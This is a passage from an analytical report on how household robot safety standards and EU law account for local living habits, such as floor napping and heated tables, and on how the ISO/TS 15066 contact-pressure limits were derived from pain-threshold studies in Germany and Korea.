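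**Hazard identification.** The designer next goes through each task and each phase of the machine's life, looking for ways it could hurt someone. Local knowledge helps again here, because knowing a habit is different from seeing what a machine will do to a person who has it. Even a designer who naps on warm floors could list "people may lie on the floor" among the limits and still think only of the bumper touching a shoulder. Someone also has to realize that the brush could catch a person's hair, which a designer who has never been to Korea could do after being told about the naps.

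In risk estimation, the designer estimates how bad the harm from each listed hazard could be and how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether the person could avoid or limit the harm. Living habits can change these estimates a great deal. For the same robot, a team that knew only homes with beds might rate exposure as rare, while a team that knew only homes with floor bedding might rate it as frequent. Sleep also affects avoidance, because a sleeping adult cannot move away from a slow machine as an awake one could.

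During risk evaluation, the designer decides whether the risk is low enough or needs reducing. Local values can also affect this decision, since people may differ over how much risk is worth accepting for a clean floor. But the designer can only evaluate hazards already on the list.

ISO 12100 sets an order for reducing risk. The designer first tries to remove the hazard through the design itself, for example by giving a robot vacuum a brush that releases hair. Safeguards come second, such as a sensor that stops the brush near a person. Information for the user, such as a warning not to lie down near the vacuum, comes last and may not replace a design change or safeguard that the designer could have used. The order also matters for local habits, because a better brush reduces the risk without requiring the household to change them, as a warning would.

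The designer then repeats the process to check whether the risk is now acceptable and whether the changes have created new hazards. For example, a sensor that stops the robot in a doorway might leave it where people trip over it. Repeating the process is a good way to find problems caused by the changes, but it is less likely to reveal a habit that everyone involved overlooked at the start, because each round begins from the same description of the home.

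Under ISO 12100, the designer is responsible for supplying local knowledge and may consult users, but doesn't have to consult anyone from the country where the machine will be sold. The Bureau of Indian Standards, in a standard that gives guidance on the procedure, recommends that a team estimate the risks together and reach a consensus. The Bureau accepts that different teams analysing similar situations will not always get the same detailed results, and recommends consulting other people with relevant knowledge to improve confidence in the findings. This advice is useful to a company selling abroad, but a team has to suspect that it is missing something before it knows whom to consult.

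### The vacuum cleaner standard

IEC's standards for household appliances come in two parts. IEC 60335-1 covers all of them, and its general rule is that an appliance in normal use must work without endangering people or surroundings, even when users are careless in ways that normal use brings. A separate Part 2 adapts these requirements to each kind of appliance. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2026), the eighth edition of IEC 60335-2-2, does this for vacuum cleaners, including "automatic battery-operated cleaners", the IEC's term for robot vacuums.

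The 2026 edition covers, as far as practicable, the common hazards that "all persons in and around the home" encounter. Household environments "include the dwelling and its associated buildings, the garden, etc." The edition also covers appliances that non-experts use for ordinary housekeeping in shops, schools, farmhouses, hotels and bed-and-breakfasts.

The standard defines a household by type of building. That is a sensible way to decide which products it covers, since a manufacturer or test laboratory can easily tell a farmhouse from a factory. But a six-bedroom house and a one-room flat where a family unrolls its bedding every night both count as dwellings. The definition does not specify what people do on the floor, where a robot vacuum operates.

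Despite the phrase "all persons", the standard generally does not take into account people whose physical, sensory or mental capabilities, or lack of experience and knowledge, prevent them from using the appliance safely without supervision or instruction. It also generally leaves out children playing with the appliance. These limits are reasonable for a vacuum cleaner that somebody pushes, because a person who cannot use it safely need not use it. But a robot vacuum that starts on a schedule can encounter anyone on the floor, whether or not they could operate it. A baby on a play mat is not using the robot or playing with it, but does lack the capabilities to use it safely. Read literally, the first exception would leave out the baby, though it seems to have been meant for operators.

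Ryu would be inside the scope on any reading, because nothing in the exceptions depends on whether a capable adult is standing up.

The seventh edition of IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2019) uses a kind of model home for at least some of its tests. It defines "normal operation" for a robot vacuum as running on a specified test carpet with a clean dust bag or filter and nothing blocking the air inlet. A frame measuring 1.5 by 1.5 metres keeps the robot on the carpet, and there are no furniture, cords or people inside it.

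The definition gives laboratories the same load on the motor each time so that they can compare measurements such as power and temperature, and it would be unfair to read it as a claim about real homes. An ordinary vacuum cleaner's normal operation is even less like home use, since its rotating brush runs without touching any surface. But the robot's test includes no loose hair and nothing for the robot to push, so a robot vacuum that would do badly with either could run on the carpet all day without showing the problem.

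### Fourteen national differences

Any interested IEC national committee can take part in the technical work on a standard, and an edition can list differences that apply in particular countries. The 2019 edition lists fourteen such differences.

| What differs | Number of entries | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of normal operation | 1 | USA |
| Classes of protection against electric shock | 2 | Canada, Japan and USA in one entry; Denmark and Norway in the other |
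| Protection against water | 1 | USA |
| Markings | 2 | USA |
| Measurement of power input | 1 | USA |
| Heating tests and surface temperature limits | 4 | USA |
| Tests for moisture and electrical leakage | 2 | USA |
| Test of handle strength | 1 | USA |

None of the entries covers where people sleep, how they heat a room or what they do on the floor. Even the American definition of normal operation is about a control that operates within the first 20 seconds of an electrical measurement. The United States appears in thirteen entries, Japan in one and South Korea in none.

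Japan's entry allows "class 0" appliances, which have basic insulation but no earth connection as a back-up. This takes buildings into account, because an appliance's safety depends partly on the wiring and sockets it is used with. The 2019 introduction also acknowledges that national wiring rules may differ. The committee could therefore handle differences between countries' homes when they were electrical and written into a rule, but wiring rules don't record habits such as napping on the living-room floor.

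The list is weak evidence about what committee members knew. Japanese or Korean delegates may have considered floor living and decided that the common requirements already covered it. They may also have seen no reason to ask for a national exception, since hair caught in a brush is dangerous everywhere. A test required for every robot vacuum would protect more people than a Korean entry in the list.

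The 2026 revision does not seem to have been about living habits either. IEC's list of its main changes includes central vacuum cleaners that run on multi-phase power, appliances that can blow or inflate, and a clearer account of which uses resemble household use. The new edition also adds "test probe 19", which represents a small child's finger, to check whether live electrical parts are accessible. This lets laboratories test for someone who would never read a manual, even though the scope still excludes children playing with the appliance. A test piece representing a sleeping person's hair could be just as simple.

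### The service robot standard and its revision

A robot that fetches a drink or helps somebody walk comes under a different standard, ISO 13482. ISO (2019) describes it as the first safety standard for service robots and says it allows close interaction and contact between robots and people. The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers three types: mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry a person. These robots are meant to improve the lives of their users "irrespective of age or capability", so the edition covers many people whom the vacuum standard generally leaves out. It applies when people use a robot for its intended purpose or "under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen".

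ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the second edition, widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in homes and businesses. It removes the clauses on robots that carry people and covers wearable robots more fully. New clauses cover cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. The draft also has clauses on collisions, autonomous decisions, people's awareness of robots, environmental conditions and navigation. Most of these clauses follow the ISO 12100 order of safe design, safeguards and information, then add verification.

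The ISO draft does not apply to cleaning robots covered by IEC 60335-2-2. This avoids subjecting one vacuum to two possibly conflicting standards, but two robots in the same living room can then fall under different rules for protecting the same toddler. A robot with several intended uses comes under the ISO draft if one of those uses is within its scope. A humanoid that vacuums and carries laundry would therefore seem to be covered. A robot vacuum with a small arm for picking up socks is a less clear case.

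The 2024 draft also changes what the standard protects. The 2014 scope mainly covers people but includes domestic animals and property where appropriate, as "safety-related objects". The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and does not mention pets or property. It could still cover a fire in a flat, since that endangers people, but it gives less support to concerns about property damage alone, such as a scorched sofa.

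ISO members voted on the draft between August and November 2024. According to a listing of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a final draft was up for formal approval from 24 July 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed that draft as in the approval phase, and DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as a planned document. There is no sign that ISO has published it since, so the 2014 edition still appears to be current. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, from September 2026, cites the 2014 edition alongside a 2025 standard for industrial robots, though this is weak evidence because researchers sometimes cite old editions.

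ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft from April 2026, is meant to hold the requirements that industrial and service robots share. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. Service robots may work with people of any age or ability and are "not limited to industrial environments". For a designer, this defines the home by its lack of control over who comes in.

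### A sleeper and a heater under both standards

Suppose a test laboratory assesses a robot vacuum like Ryu's against the IEC standard. The general rule in IEC 60335-1 would cover an adult asleep on the floor, because an appliance must not endanger people in normal use, and cleaning a living-room floor is normal use. The laboratory then needs a specific requirement for the brush. Part 1 requires moving parts to be enclosed or placed out of reach as far as the appliance's function allows. A brush that has to touch the carpet cannot be fully enclosed, so this requirement helps less than it would with a fan.

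IEC clarified in 2019 that the test in clause 19.7 applies to vacuum cleaners with a motorised brush. The laboratory simulates a jam by locking the moving parts, then checks that the motor does not overheat. A vacuum that stops its motor in time can pass while still holding somebody's hair, because the test covers only the danger that a jam will overheat the motor and so endanger the house.

An examiner who had read about the Changwon incident might still refuse the vacuum under either of two passages in the standard. Under the 2019 introduction, an appliance that complies with the text does not necessarily comply with the standard's safety principles if it has "other features" that impair the level of safety. The standard also covers "abnormal situations that can be expected in practice". Without knowing about the incident, though, an examiner would have little reason to test whether the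 vacuum could catch the hair of someone lying on the floor.

The portable heater is harder to cover under the IEC standard because it is a second appliance. IEC 60335-1 requires the vacuum to cause no danger to its surroundings, which ought to include fire. But the heater has its own Part 2, IEC 60335-2-30, and separate laboratories could approve the two products without testing them together. Under the 2019 vacuum standard, if one appliance combines functions from different Part 2 standards, the laboratory applies each standard and considers how one function influences the other. That rule would cover a vacuum with a built-in heater but not a vacuum and a heater bought separately, although the two interacted in the Tokyo Fire Department's experiments.

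The result changes if the machine is a laundry robot instead of a vacuum, because the ISO draft then applies. The draft defines contact as zero distance between the robot and an object, "including human", with no condition about posture, so its clauses on collisions and object sensing are relevant to a sleeper. Designers should also consider sleepers under the clause on people's awareness of robots. The draft bases how dependable a safety function must be on severity, probability of occurrence and the possibility of avoidance. A sleeper has almost no possibility of avoidance, and the probability of occurrence is higher where people often sleep on floors. Local habits could therefore raise the engineering requirement for the sensor that detects people, provided the manufacturer knows about them.

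The draft covers the heater even better. It defines a *hazardous obstacle* as something that "can cause harm if it comes into contact or collision with the robot". A lit heater on a smooth floor fits that definition well, though the harm may come minutes after the contact, when the heater reaches the sofa. A manufacturer that takes the definition seriously would have to list the objects in a home that are dangerous to touch or push. The 2019 vacuum standard has no equivalent definition, and the draft, which describes the Tokyo problem most clearly, does not apply to the kind of robot involved.

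Both exercises depend on someone thinking of the hazard. For the laundry robot, that is the manufacturer's risk assessor, who works from a list of significant hazards and the ISO 12100 procedure. For the vacuum, the IEC committee is supposed to have done much of the thinking already. Its standard takes precedence over generic standards on the same subject, on the grounds that the committee considered them when it wrote the requirements for appliances. A small manufacturer therefore gets a great deal of expert work for the price of a document, but a hazard the committee missed can go undetected at every laboratory that follows the standard.

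A specific test would be the more reliable remedy for hair. The laboratory could pin a wig to the test carpet and measure the robot's pull with a force gauge at the pinned end. The committee would have to decide how much pull is too much, but would not need to know how many Koreans nap on the floor. For the heater, the laboratory could put a light, upright weight on smooth boards and measure how far the robot pushes it. Neither test would catch everything. Each would also add some cost to every model, which the few known accidents may not justify, but the committee would at least have made that decision deliberately.

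### Whose behaviour counts as normal

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, has criticised the revision of ISO 13482 on broader grounds. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, a May 2026 interview in IEEE Spectrum, Lee argues that people and robots change each other's behaviour, so safety is a property of the two together. A robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults "is not really a domestic humanoid at all". This is also an objection to narrowing the intended domain until the failures fall outside it, which Bennaceur and colleagues allow as one possible repair.

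Lee's most important point is that somebody has to decide whose behaviour is normal. Lee asks "Whose gait sets the baseline?", and also whose threshold of acceptable risk and whose idea of safe judgment should apply. Lee regards these as value judgments that a committee cannot avoid; it can only choose whether to make them openly and with the right people present. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, but Lee says the groups writing the standard do not systematically include the people most affected.

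The vacuum standard gives some support to this. A committee that specifies a carpet, a frame and a clean filter has chosen a reference case, even if it only wanted repeatable measurements. Making an exception for people who cannot use an appliance safely is also a choice, and it relies on assumptions about the ordinary user. Both choices are defensible.

Lee does not mention sleeping on the floor, and most of the examples concern age and ability more than country. But these categories overlap, so a committee that consulted older people in Korea about home robots might have heard about floor naps without setting out to study culture. A national delegation might still miss this, because its members may know about the habit but not think of it while discussing brush motors.

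The interview's introduction goes too far in describing the revision as setting no limits and proposing no test methods. The 2024 draft has a verification subclause for most hazards, including autonomous decisions, and a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform. Lee makes the narrower claim that the standard lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for hazards that arise from the relationship between person and robot. The draft's two annexes with examples of test methods are consistent with this claim, since they cover braking distance and boarding a lift. The complaint about enforcement is weaker, because ISO has no power to enforce its standards.

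The committee has good reasons not to define normal behaviour. A general standard cannot describe every home, and a list of local habits would be long, incomplete and soon out of date. The list might also reinforce stereotypes, for example by including a floor-sleeping test for Korea but not for Britain, where people also end up on the floor when they fall and cannot get up. The ISO draft instead requires a risk assessment "for the particular application being considered" where its own measures do not fit. The manufacturer knows what the robot does and where it will be sold, so it is better placed than a committee to ask how people there live.

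This reply is right about the division of labour, but it depends on the manufacturer asking, which ISO 12100 does not require. Manufacturers also vary in skill. BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-2* describes a companion guide to ISO 13482 that includes extra help for users with limited experience of risk assessment. The reply is even weaker for robot vacuums, because the IEC standard depends more on requirements and tests the committee has already chosen.

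ISO could require a robot's manufacturer to record its assumptions about the home without deciding how people ought to live. The record would state where the manufacturer expects people to sit and sleep, how it expects them to heat the room, which countries' homes it considered and whom it asked. An entry such as "people sleep in beds" would be quick to write, and a Korean reviewer could question it because some Koreans sleep on the floor. The manufacturer would still choose whose behaviour counted as normal, but that choice would be recorded. The law where the robot is sold would determine whether anyone outside the company could read the record.

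## What European law says about the place of use

A company that sells a household robot in the European Union must document some of its assumptions about the home, and public authorities can ask to see them. Three EU regulations, covering AI, machinery and consumer products in general, set out what the company must consider, and they apply directly in all 27 member states. The AI Act comes closest to requiring that a robot's training fit the homes where it will work, but after a July 2026 amendment, that duty will probably not apply directly to most household robots.

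### The AI Act's rule on settings

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) starts from the intentions of the *provider*, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) defines *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, advertisements and technical documentation count as evidence of that purpose. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The ISO definition similarly covers foreseeable human behaviour.

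If a system meets the legal tests for *high-risk*, Article 9 requires its provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also consider the context in which people will presumably use the system, and whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

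Under Article 10(4), training, validation and testing data must take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to be used, as far as the intended purpose requires. In Jackson's terms, the provider has to check part of the specification S against the environment E. For a floor robot, the geographical setting might include the layout of Korean flats, and the behavioural setting might include people napping on the floor.

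The duty to "take into account" a system's setting doesn't specify how much of the data must come from that setting. A provider could train a robot in 10,000 American homes, add 50 Spanish ones and test whether that was enough. This might even be good engineering, since a robot can learn about door handles as well in American homes as in Spanish ones. Article 42 presumes that a system complies if it was trained and tested on data that reflect its setting, but the act doesn't specify how closely the data must reflect it.

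*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change Article 10(4), but it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

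### Machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It legally requires a risk assessment that is much like the ISO 12100 procedure and covers foreseeable misuse.

The regulation protects any "exposed person", meaning anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone. This includes a person asleep beside a machine, whether or not they switched it on. But the regulation excludes household appliances already covered by the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules, almost certainly including robot vacuums.

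Extra requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The risk assessment must cover hazards from any later change in behaviour that the manufacturer intends and can foresee when it sells the machine. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data about its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. Authorities can request these data to check that the machine complies. Such data might have shown whether a robot vacuum moved the heater in the empty Tokyo flat.

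The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers robots that learn only before they leave the factory. A humanoid robot with a fixed neural network may not count. It could still fail in situations that were missing from the homes it was trained in, and it couldn't learn to handle them through use.

Under the 2026 amendment, Articles 9 and 10 of the AI Act will also not apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect these and other articles. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety and standards, describes this change as a late proposal that long remained contentious. The Commission has to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but it need not copy the wording of Article 10(4), so the word "behavioural"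 could easily be left out.

### Products used by different people, and beside other products

*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, covers risks to consumers that more specific EU laws do not cover. Under the regulation, a product is safe if it presents no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use".

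A safety assessment must consider which categories of consumers use the product, especially children, older people and people with disabilities. The vacuum cleaner standard, however, generally doesn't cover people who cannot use the appliance safely without help. The assessment must also consider how gender differences affect health and safety. Hair length is arguably one such difference, since women on average have longer hair, which a brush can catch.

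Another criterion is the effect a product has on other products, where people can be expected to use them together. This fits the case of a robot vacuum and a heater better than separate tests of each appliance. A vacuum maker could argue that electrical safety law already covers the fire risk, so this regulation would not apply to that risk.

When no recognised European standard or national legal requirement gives a product a presumption of safety, the assessment also considers national standards from the country of sale and consumers' reasonable expectations about safety. Both could bring local habits into the assessment, but only if somebody has written the relevant standard or can show what people expect.

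| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | 13 December 2024 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in its Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | by 2 August 2028 |

### A humanoid sold in Spain

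Suppose a company trains a humanoid robot mostly in American and Chinese homes and first sells it in the EU in March 2028, to Spanish families. The robot tidies rooms, fetches things and does the laundry.

The company first has to decide whether the humanoid is a household appliance. If it is, and it connects by Wi-Fi, the radio-equipment rules cover its safety instead of the Machinery Regulation. A robot that only does housework could reasonably be classed as an appliance, but one that also helps an older person out of a chair is much harder to class that way. A cautious company would probably treat it as machinery, because the Machinery Regulation's requirements deal with autonomous movement and learning.

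Under the EU AI Act, AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component, or is itself the machine, and the law requires an outside body to assess that machine. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment when self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. A humanoid robot could therefore be high-risk if a learned vision system determines when its arm must stop near a person. If a conventional force limiter does that job and the learned software only folds shirts, the robot probably isn't high-risk. Under the 2026 amendment, AI whose failure would endanger someone is a safety component whatever its maker calls it, but it is high-risk only if the machine also requires outside assessment.

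If the humanoid is an appliance, it probably isn't high-risk either. Under the radio-equipment rules, a manufacturer can assess health and safety itself. Under the amendment, an outside assessment doesn't make a product high-risk if it is required only for other risks, such as radio interference.

Emotion recognition is different because it is on the AI Act's own list of high-risk uses. The rules for listed uses start in December 2027, before the humanoid goes on sale, so Articles 9 and 10 would probably apply directly to this function if the humanoid guesses its owners' moods from their faces. Article 10(4) would then require the company to use data suited to Spanish faces, but it would not directly require data on Spanish floors.

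**What the company must document.** Under the machinery rules, the company must assess the robot's risks, draw up technical documentation and declare that the robot complies. It must keep the documentation for at least ten years and show authorities the source code if they need it to check compliance. The instructions must be in a language that Spain chooses. For an autonomous mobile machine, they must also describe its intended travel, working areas and danger zones, so an assumption such as "the floor is clear" ought to appear there. Buyers have no right to see the rest of the technical documentation. If the humanoid is high-risk, the Commission's new requirements on data and risk management, due by August 2028, may also apply.

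None of the three laws lists the habits a company must consider, so the company has to identify them itself. One obvious example is the use of the *mesa camilla*, a round table with a cloth down to the floor and often a heater underneath. People sit with their legs under the cloth to keep warm. A humanoid trained in Ohio might mistake the cloth for laundry, or push a chair under it and against the heater. This would resemble the Tokyo accidents, except that someone's legs could be under the table.

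External roller shutters can make a Spanish living room almost dark at noon, which is a problem for a robot that relies on cameras. Tiled floors are slippery after mopping, so a two-legged robot can slip and fall on someone. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately, and a robot that takes spoken commands must understand them to do so. The Spanish command *para* means "stop", but it is also the common preposition "for". A robot that stopped whenever it heard the word would keep stopping during ordinary conversation, but ignoring the word could be dangerous.

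The company would still need to find out how common each of these is. Many Spaniards have never owned a heated table, and a flat in Bilbao may have more in common with one in Lyon than with a village house in Andalusia. Training outside the EU is also a poor measure of how unfamiliar a home will be to a robot. The Japanese *kotatsu* is also a heated table with a cover that people put their legs under, so a robot trained in Japan might cope with a *mesa camilla* better than one trained in Sweden.

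### Who decides which setting counts

Under the AI Act, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, and under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer determines a machine's limits. An authority can later disagree with the company about what is foreseeable. For example, a Spanish authority that knows about heated tables can dispute a risk assessment that leaves them out.

The authority can act against a machine that meets every essential requirement in the Machinery Regulation. If it finds that the machine still presents a risk, it must require the company to remove the risk, withdraw the machine or recall it. The Commission then reviews the decision. This power suits specification failures, but the authority may act late, because it needs sufficient reason to suspect a risk before it investigates, and that reason may well be an accident.

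Spain cannot require its own heated-table test before sale, because member states may not obstruct machines that comply with the regulation. One assessment therefore has to serve for homes in both Finland and Andalusia. This greatly benefits manufacturers and probably buyers, who get more choice and lower prices, but much of the local knowledge may be gained only after the robot is in people's homes.

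A company might also try to narrow the intended purpose, for instance by printing "not for use where people lie on the floor". Its advertisements could undermine this if they show the humanoid working around a family at home. People will predictably still lie on the floor, so the risk assessment would have to cover use around them as foreseeable misuse.

Narrowing the intended use does more to limit a provider's duties under Article 10(4), which refers to the setting where the provider intends the system to be used and does not mention misuse. A provider that excluded people lying on the floor from the intended use might have to assess the danger to them but not include them in its training data. That would be odd, since anyone who assessed the danger properly would recommend collecting that data.

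Selling the robot "for professionals only" is less promising, because the European Union states in the preamble to the General Product Safety Regulation that the rules should also cover products designed only for professionals that later reach the consumer market. Other restrictions are honest. For example, a company can sell a humanoid that cannot climb stairs for use on one floor, because a buyer can easily check for stairs. A restriction to homes where nobody ever falls and lies on the floor would be different, because no buyer can promise that.

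A provider can also avoid the AI Act's rules for a high-risk model by selling at least one unit before they start. The 2026 amendment then lets the provider keep selling that model without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design. The amendment doesn't settle whether retraining the software is such a change, which matters for robots that get frequent updates. It is also unclear whether the Commission will include a similar exemption in the new machinery requirements.

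### Buyers outside the EU

These duties apply to products sold or put into use in the EU, including those offered online to EU consumers. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) makes member states responsible for protecting people "on their territory". A family in Casablanca that buys the same humanoid would benefit from the European rules only if the company used the safer design everywhere. The company would often do this for hardware, because a second production line is expensive. Software is easier to vary, so the company could send the version trained on Spanish homes only to Spain. An order to correct a dangerous machine covers units sold throughout the EU but not those sold in Morocco.

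US law also refers to the place of use, but mainly to decide which products it covers. The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a consumer product partly as an article for use "in or around a permanent or temporary household or residence". Like the scope of the vacuum cleaner standard, this identifies a home by the type of building. The definition has no equivalent of Article 10(4), so it would not require a company to check whether a robot trained in suburban houses can work safely in a crowded flat in Queens.

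## Contact limits for robots and the people they were measured on

A robot arm that works beside people will sometimes bump into them, so its maker needs to know how hard a bump is acceptable. In 2016 ISO published figures for this in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, which are industrial arms that share a workspace with people, with no fence between them. The specification covers only industrial robots, but ISO says its safety principles can be useful in other areas of robotics, so a company designing a household robot may well start from it.

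Each figure in the specification is a domain assumption about human bodies, usually the pressure or force a person can bear at a given spot. Researchers measured many of the pressures on 100 adults in Mainz, Germany, and the specification applies them to everyone who works near such a robot.

### From a pain threshold to a permitted speed

ISO distinguishes *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot traps part of the body against something, from *transient* contact, in which that part of the body is free to recoil. For each kind, the robot has to stay below a maximum pressure and a maximum force. The pressure limit matters mainly for edges and corners, and the force limit for broad or padded surfaces, which can overload deep tissue even when the pressure on the skin is low.

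DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, reprints the pressure limits for 29 points on the body and the force limits for 12 regions. At the lower back, the quasi-static limits are 210 newtons of force and 210 newtons per square centimetre of pressure, roughly the weight of a 21-kilogram suitcase on an area the size of a fingernail. Both limits double for transient contact.

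To turn a limit into a speed, the specification treats the body region as a mass attached to a spring. It assumes that all the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring:

½μv² = F² / 2k, which gives v = F / √(μk)

Here v is the speed at which robot and person approach each other, F is the permitted force, and k is the stiffness of the body region. The combined mass μ comes from 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R, where m_H is the effective mass of the body region and m_R is half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the full mass of whatever it is carrying.

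Suppose an arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts carries a 2-kilogram load and bumps someone's lower back with a corner whose contact area is one square centimetre. The robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms. The specification gives the back an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 35 newtons per millimetre, so μ is 8 kilograms. Over one square centimetre, the transient pressure and force limits both allow 420 newtons. The permitted speed is therefore 420 / √(8 × 35,000), or about 0.79 metres per second, a slow walking pace.

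The permitted speed is proportional to the limit, so lowering the limit by 10% slows the robot by 10%. Body mass matters much less. The specification's body masses probably come from a 1988 report in its bibliography on the mass distribution of male American military aviators. Using the masses of people with smaller bodies would hardly change the permitted speed. If the effective mass of the back were 30 kilograms instead of 40, the speed would rise only to 0.82 metres per second.

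### One hundred people in Mainz

The University of Mainz finished measuring pain thresholds for the accident insurers in 2014. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, it tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. DGUV's summary does not give the participants' nationalities.

The researchers used an algometer, a device that pushes a small plunger against the body with steadily rising force. A film on the plunger recorded how the pressure was distributed, and participants pressed a button when the pressure began to hurt. The researchers tested each of the 29 points in three rounds.

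Pain thresholds varied widely. At the pad of the index finger, pain began at a peak pressure of 84 newtons per square centimetre at the 10th percentile and 341 at the 90th. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age had only a minor effect. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) calls the group representative. The group may be representative of a German factory, but families usually include fewer metalworkers and more people under 18.

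To get a single limit from these results, DGUV and ISO chose the third quartile, so about three in four participants had already felt pain at or below the pressure that became the limit. A limit meant to spare most people any pain would be set at a low percentile. At the finger pad, the 10th percentile is less than a third of the published limit of 270.

The choice is easier to defend as protection against injury. In 12,047 measurements, the Mainz researchers saw 16 small bruises and concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit for healthy people. They warned that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

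For the force limits, the insurers' research institute reviewed 180 publications, looking for forces too small to cause even minor injuries. The doubling for transient contact is based on two papers, one a 1997 Japanese study of pain tolerance by Yamada and colleagues. The finished limits therefore combine measurements from Germany and Japan, and probably the body masses of American pilots.

### Korean men and a second German group

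Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, repeated the pressure measurements on 90 South Korean men aged 20 to 50, at 15 points on the body. At 14 of those points, the third quartile of the men's pain thresholds is below the published limit, typically about 60% of it. At the thigh, the Korean figure is 94 newtons per square centimetre and the limit is 250. The Korean figure is higher than the limit only at the back of the hand.

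Differences between German and Korean bodies may not explain why the limit looks too high for Koreans, because another group in Germany had pressures that were mostly lower still. The Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, repeated the measurements on 11 people with the same algometer as the Mainz team. Behrens and Pliske (2019) report the results in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. The Magdeburg third quartile is lower than the Korean one at 13 of the 14 points that both teams tested.

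The table shows how each result would affect the robot that bumps somebody in the lower back. For comparison, the table doubles every measured pressure, as the specification does, and keeps everything else the same.

| Measurements used | Pressure at lower back (N/cm²) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainz, third quartile (published limit) | 210 | 0.79 |
| Korean men, third quartile | 115 | 0.43 |
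| Magdeburg, third quartile | 66 | 0.25 |
| Korean men, 10th percentile | 54 | 0.20 |

Using the Korean figure instead of the Mainz one would nearly halve the robot's speed. Using the second German group's figure would cut the speed by more than two-thirds, so the two German groups differ more from each other than the Mainz group does from the Korean one.

Participants in Mainz and Magdeburg were almost equally sensitive to force at the chewing muscle. Half had felt pain by the time the plunger pushed with 15 newtons in Mainz and 14 in Magdeburg. Yet the median peak pressure was 66 newtons per square centimetre in Mainz and 26 in Magdeburg. The difference probably lies in how each team recorded or processed the pressure under the plunger, although Behrens and Pliske could not identify the cause. They do not believe that the Mainz pressures represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they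 strongly recommend replacing them in future standards. Eleven people is a small sample for that advice, but the Korean results also point to lower limits.

### How much nationality could explain

These studies cannot show whether Koreans and Germans differ in how much pressure they can bear, because too much else differed between them. Park and colleagues tested only men, and two-thirds of them were under 30. The younger men had lower thresholds at every point, by up to about a third, so part of the gap between Mainz and Korea could come from age. (Mainz found little effect of age, which makes this harder to judge.)

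The teams also explained pain differently to participants. Behrens and Pliske asked them to stop at the first slight pain. Park and colleagues asked for 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, and told the men that this was half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* measured the onset of pain in 40 healthy men at the same South Korean university as Park's study. Its third quartile for the first body point, which is the forehead in the standard numbering, is 61 newtons per square centimetre. Park's figure for the forehead is 124, about twice as high, though the two studies asked the men about different levels of pain.

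Individuals differ more than that. Among Park's participants, the pressure at which the lower back began to hurt was about three times as high at the 95th percentile as at the 5th. In the example, a robot would need to be limited to 0.55 metres per second for the man at the 95th percentile and 0.18 for the man at the 5th. Sex also matters at some points on the body. In the Magdeburg impact tests, men's thresholds were nearly twice as high as women's at the breastbone, with no clear difference at the fingertips, though only ten men and ten women took part. A company that based its limit on a group of men would therefore put women in its own country at greater risk than any of these studies shows for men abroad.

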